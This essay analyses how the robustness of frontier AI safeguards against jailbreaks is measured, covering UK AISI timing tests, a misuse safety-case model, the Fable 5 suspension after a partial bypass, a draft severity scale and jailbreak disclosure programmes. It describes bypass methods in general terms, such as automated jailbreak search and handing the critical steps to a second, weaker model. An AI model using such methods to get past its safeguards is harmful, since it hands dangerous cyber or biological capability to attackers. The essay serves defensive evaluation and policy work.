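UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, now uses a version of this measure. Its experts try to find a universal jailbreak and record how long it takes. The table combines two timings from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* with later results for GPT-5.5 (The Decoder), Claude Fable 5 (SC Media), GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) and Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic's *System Card*, 2026). A private company tested Claude Fable 5.1, and UK AISI ran all the other tests.

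| System | Type of misuse | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness |
| Unnamed, six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | New universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyber | A few hours, then about two days | Jailbreak for single answers, then for multi-step actions, but not for complete long tasks |
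| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Cyber | About 74 hours | No universal jailbreak |

The times taken to breach the two unnamed systems differ by a factor of about 40, which UK AISI presents as a sign of progress, but each system was timed only once. If the chance of success per hour is constant, a single breach after six hours is compatible with a mean effort from about 1.6 to 237 hours. By the same reasoning, two times that differ by a factor of 40 are compatible with a true ratio between roughly 1 and 1,600. The case for real progress depends as much on the kind of attack, since the older system was breached with a method that was already public.

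Progress has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that UK AISI's testers needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, but ten minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and more capable models were not reliably more robust. UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences.

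The cyber results are hard to compare. UK AISI warned that its times for Fable 5 do not measure relative robustness, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the testers read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and showed them in real time how the classifiers labelled each message. Real attackers don't have this access and, unlike paid testers, have to worry about losing their accounts. But attackers can keep going after a tester's contract ends, and there are many more of them.

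Expert hours also don't measure what the experts already know. Some of OpenAI's outside testers have worked on many launches and build on earlier attacks, so a breach after six hours may depend on years of practice. Computing power is also part of an attacker's effort. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI testers using software to send a model thousands of automated prompts, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

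OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on a similar search before it released GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The best universal jailbreak from the search at first succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and OpenAI's fixes cut this to zero. But UK AISI kept finding other universal jailbreaks, and expects more testing to find similar ones. The zero is the failure rate for one known attack, so it is little help in estimating the effort needed to find another. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

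The 74 hours of testing that found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 are less reassuring when compared with a public contest. In 2025, Anthropic invited people to break its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that monitor conversations with a model. According to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. Within five days they had broken the system and found a universal jailbreak. If breaking a system takes 3,700 hours on average, a 74-hour test will find no universal jailbreak 98% of the time. Fable 5.1 could therefore be as breakable as the 2025 system was, although professional testers may achieve more per hour than a crowd does.

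The result also depends on what counts as a breach. The company that spent the 74 hours reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that Fable 5.1 had supplied only material that its policy allows or parts that looked harmless on their own. In four cases, the testers still got a working exploit after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help. A developer who counts only what one model does alone will record no breach in these cases, even though the attack would harm its victim about as much.

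### From effort to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. To build one for misuse, a developer can start with the testers' estimate of the mean effort needed for a breach, then estimate how many people will attack, how long they will try, and what happens after one succeeds.

Suppose the mean effort is 40 hours for an expert. The table gives every attacker's budget in expert hours, so an afternoon of a novice's work might count as six minutes of expert time.

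| Attackers | Number per year | Expert hours each | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| Persistent | 50 | 4 | 9.5% | 4.8 |
| Skilled | 5 | 40 | 63% | 3.2 |

About ten attackers a year succeed. If one in ten shares the method, and 200 people a day use it until the developer blocks it five days later, copying leads to about 1,000 misuses a year. The ten original attackers add only ten more if each uses their own method once. If one misuse in 1,000 causes $1 million of damage, the expected damage is about $1 million a year.

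Nearly all of this damage comes from people who made almost no effort, so the time until a fix matters as much as the mean effort of 40 hours. Blocking a shared method after one day instead of five would cut the expected damage to about $220,000. Raising the mean effort tenfold, to 400 hours, would cut it to about $120,000.

For a biological weapon, a fix the next day comes too late, so the developer has to worry mainly about the few most capable attackers. A group prepared to spend 400 expert hours would almost certainly succeed if a breach took 40 hours on average, and would still have a 63% chance if it took 400.

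The estimates of the attackers' numbers and budgets are the weakest part of such a case, because testing the model can't provide them. The actual numbers and budgets also change with the defence. When a model becomes harder to attack, some people are discouraged from trying and others move to a less protected model.

### Three days after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore supposed to keep that ability from the general public. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, an older model answers instead.

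According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its staff, the US government, UK AISI and private companies had together spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours and the chance of success per hour was constant, this gives 95% confidence that the mean effort needed to find one is above 1,000 hours. An expert with ten hours would then have at most about a 1% chance of finding one.

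The same figure is much less reassuring for a product that Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people can use. If one in 100,000 of 300 million users spent an hour looking for a universal jailbreak, they would spend 3,000 hours in total, as much as all the testers did. If they were as skilled as the testers and each jailbreak took 1,000 hours on average, they could expect to find about three. Most users are less skilled than the testers, but the testing was still not strong evidence that the safeguards would last long.

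A narrower bypass caused the first serious trouble for the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government issued an export control order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

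The government cited national security. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics, so the public account of the government's reasoning comes mostly from the company that disagreed with it. The government still had reasonable grounds for concern. Only the safeguards kept the public from using an unusually capable hacking tool, and outsiders had got past part of them within three days. On 12 June, it may not have been clear how much further the same approach could go. As The Decoder pointed out, Anthropic had spent months warning about the dangers of models in this class.

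Anthropic disputed how much the bypass mattered, calling the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It also argued that developers could release almost nothing if every narrow bypass were a reason to recall a model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reports that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The tests are good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about what a longer search along the same lines would have found.

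The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. In September, Fable 5.1's updated safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but still more than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

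### Four criteria for severity

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. People can even disagree about whether something is a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a separate case, shortly after the launch, in which Anthropic said a claimed jailbreak was not a real one.

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria:

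| Criterion | What raises the score | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers well beyond their existing tools | Harm per use |
| Breadth | The same method works for many tasks or targets | How many kinds of request fail |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the method into an attack takes little skill or work | How many people can use it |
| Discoverability | The method is public or easy to find | How many people learn of it, and how soon |

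Discoverability and ease of weaponisation affect strategic selection most directly, because they help determine how much traffic will move to the weakness. Breadth also matters, because a universal jailbreak attracts people with many different aims. Capability gain affects how much damage each use does, and it would matter just as much if only one person knew the method.

Graders add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if the developer can't fix the problem soon or if an attacker could combine it with another weakness, but they can't lower it. Adding makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk by the same factor, such as ten, because the sum then corresponds to a product of risk factors, much like the product of users, days and damage in the safety case.

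A jailbreak's score can change while the model stays the same. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps the method confidential, but it gets full marks once someone publishes the method. A developer who waits for the higher score may therefore respond too late. The score for capability gain can instead fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero for capability gain now that every scanner detects it.

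A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets a grade of CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass would put it at or near that level, so its grade would depend almost entirely on the comparison with other models, which Anthropic ran itself. The scale also grades only the jailbreak that someone has found, with no direct weight for what a quick discovery suggests about those still unfound, which could be a government's main concern.

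Severity ratings that count discoverability can also understate a serious problem. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It described a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to discover, easy to weaponise and universal, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that one criminal group keeps to itself would not fit that description, so it would be rated below critical unless the graders used their discretion to raise its level.

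### Who reports jailbreaks, and who grades them

Developers can grade only the jailbreaks they know about. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that outside researchers often have no safe way to report one. They draw partly on their own experience. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

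They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies pay bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants have to be accepted first and sign an agreement not to disclose their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor.

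Both companies also grade the reports themselves, using criteria they don't publish for these programmes. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to play down a successful attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports at all, since a written record could later help prove negligence. This motive is plausible, but a company could just as easily leave an email unanswered because its team is understaffed.

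Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that there are good reasons for some secrecy. If a researcher publishes a working method before the developer has blocked it, anyone else can use it with almost no effort. They would keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period, and let them warn governments and other affected companies. They also want published grading criteria and an appeal to an independent expert.

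Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on the feedback buttons and forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They tried Google's forms and found no place to describe a method and no promise of a reply. Google's argument is stronger for weaknesses that return in new wording after every fix, but developers still need to hear about them.

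Anthropic has partly addressed the criticism, at least for cyberattacks. Its programme for Fable 5 is open to anyone and requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, even though Anthropic itself has warned that people who find jailbreaks may sell them on the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels.

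In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them consistently and alert every affected developer at once. They would model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. FLARE-AI, a free tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

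The clearinghouse would publish how often researchers find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. Developers could use the repair times directly in a safety case. The number of reports would be harder to interpret, because people who plan to use or sell a jailbreak won't report it, and a better reporting channel can raise the count even while the safeguards improve. If the clearinghouse also asked researchers how long they had searched, including when they found nothing, it could estimate the effort a breach takes from many attempts instead of one or two timings per model.
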